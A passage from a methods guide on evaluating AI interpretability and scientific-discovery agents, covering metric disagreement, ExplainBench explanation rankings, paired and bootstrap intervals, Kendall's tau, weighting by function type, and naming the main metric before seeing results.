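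Scoring an agent by its best run is fair when the user can also identify that run. The swap test needs no reference, and Haklay and colleagues suggest using it to choose among runs. But a score that compares an explanation with a planted answer isn't available on a real system, where the answer is unknown. The agent then has to choose for itself, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that agents don't consistently choose the best of their own candidate laws. The evaluator should therefore score the explanation the agent submits, and can report the best candidate's score separately to show how much a better choice would have raised the score.

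### When two scores measure different things

Some metrics appear to conflict because they score different pieces of work. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, the descriptive score depends on the rule the model reports, while the functional score depends on predictions it makes without stating a rule. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and both scores would be correct. The paper compares levels of complexity rather than agents. The two scores differ on harder formal languages, and they also diverge for the utility equations between two and four goods.

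For equations, the scales differ as well. The descriptive score is one minus the error in the parameters, and an answer that ignores the data can still score high. In the functional test, the model chooses which of two baskets has the higher utility, so guessing would be right about half the time. With such different baselines, the two scores could follow different trends even if the model's understanding changed in the same way. For a cleaner comparison, a second model that hasn't seen the observations could predict the same outputs from the written hypothesis.

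The experiment in which GPT-4o paused to write Python programs also tried two other kinds of writing. The full results show how a single average can hide what an approach is good for:

| What GPT-4o wrote | Programs | Formal languages | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |
| A description of its hypothesis | 47.6 | 28.6 | 38.8 |
| A Python program | 19.2 | 22.8 | 39.9 |
| A free analysis of the data | 50.8 | 34.7 | 38.0 |

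Writing a program has the lowest average, 27.3, but ranks first for equations. Free analysis has the highest average, 41.2, but ranks third for equations. The three kinds of writing differ by less than two points on equations, so their order there may be due to chance.

*ExplainBench* scores how well agents do a task separately from how well they explain it. Of the five coding agents it tested, trae-agent fixed the most bugs but ranked fourth for its explanations. OpenHands ranked fourth at fixing bugs and first at explaining its fixes. GPT-5-mini answered each question five times, and the standard errors were below 0.01.

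The ranking may reflect the agents' instructions more than how well they understood the bugs. To submit a fix, OpenHands must run a tool whose description includes a request for a clear summary of what the agent did and what resulted. The equivalent tool in trae-agent has no field for a message, so that agent's explanations are often short or missing. The prompt for mini-SWE-agent, which had the lowest explanation score, doesn't mention explanations. When the benchmark's builders had another agent test and revise the explanations, every agent's score rose, by 10.9 percent on average, at a cost of about five cents per explanation. Evaluators comparing interpretability agents should give them all the same request for a report, unless they want to compare the products in their default configurations.

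### Reporting a comparison

#### Pairing the functions

When two agents explain the same functions, the evaluator should subtract one score from the other for each function and then average the differences. Some functions are hard for both agents, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

Suppose A passes 60 of 100 functions and B passes 50. If the evaluator treats these as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, and the 95 percent interval for A's lead runs from −0.04 to 0.24. Now suppose both agents passed the same 48 functions, A alone passed 12, and B alone passed 2. The paired standard error is about 0.036, and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17. The paired interval is narrower because it accounts for B almost never succeeding where A failed.

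#### Functions and runs

An interval should reflect chance in both the choice of functions and the variation between runs. Running one agent 50 times on ten functions gives a precise score for those ten functions but little information about its score on others.

A *bootstrap* can include both sources. The evaluator draws functions at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and draws from each function's runs in the same way. The evaluator then calculates the difference between the agents. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the differences from several thousand repetitions. If some results share an earlier step, as the groupings in Haklay and colleagues' experiment do, the evaluator should draw whole analyses and keep their groupings together. With only five or six circuits, no formula gives a dependable interval over tasks, so it is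 better to print every result.

Scores from a judge or reader model need the same care. The small standard errors in *ExplainBench* seem to measure how much scores vary when GPT-5-mini answers again. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across bugs, the choice of 297 bugs would by itself add a standard error of about 0.017.

#### Agreement between metrics

An evaluator who uses two metrics can report how often they put results in the same order. *Kendall's rank correlation* does this by checking every pair:

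τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs).

If there are no ties, a Kendall's τ of 1 means that two metrics put every pair of runs in the same order, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half of the pairs. In Haklay and colleagues' IOI results for GPT-2 small, τ between the tightness of the groups and agreement with the experts was 0.739, so the two scores put about 87 percent of pairs in the same order. For colored objects, τ was 0.318, which corresponds to about 66 percent.

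The correlation between metrics should cover the systems a reader might choose between. In *LLM-SRBench*, adding weak methods raises the agreement between form and fit without making it easier to choose among the strong ones. It also helps to calculate the correlation over individual explanations, because two metrics can rank the agents identically and still disagree about which of an agent's explanations are right.

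#### Results by type

Each kind of function should have its own row, including the number of functions of that kind. An overall average can follow, as long as the evaluator states the weights. FIND has 1,000 numeric functions and 75 relation modules, so an average over functions barely reflects performance on relations. Averaging over categories instead gives each relation module as much weight as 13 numeric functions.

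#### Choosing the metric beforehand

The evaluator should name the main metric before seeing any results. If two agents are equally good and each of five independent metrics is equally likely to rank either one first, a given agent will win on at least one metric 97 percent of the time. Someone who chooses the metric afterwards can therefore nearly always find one that favors their preferred agent. Other metrics are still worth reporting if the evaluator labels them as secondary.

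The main metric should match how people will use the explanations. A user who can easily check each explanation should prefer agent P to agent Q, because the explanations left after discarding the bad half are exact. The right score for this user is the pass rate on many inputs. A user who can't check the explanations and needs a prediction for a single input should prefer Q, which is right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for P. Here the right score is average accuracy. If the user is looking for exceptions, neither score is enough, because neither shows whether Q's errors are scattered across the inputs or all fall in the region the user needs to know about.
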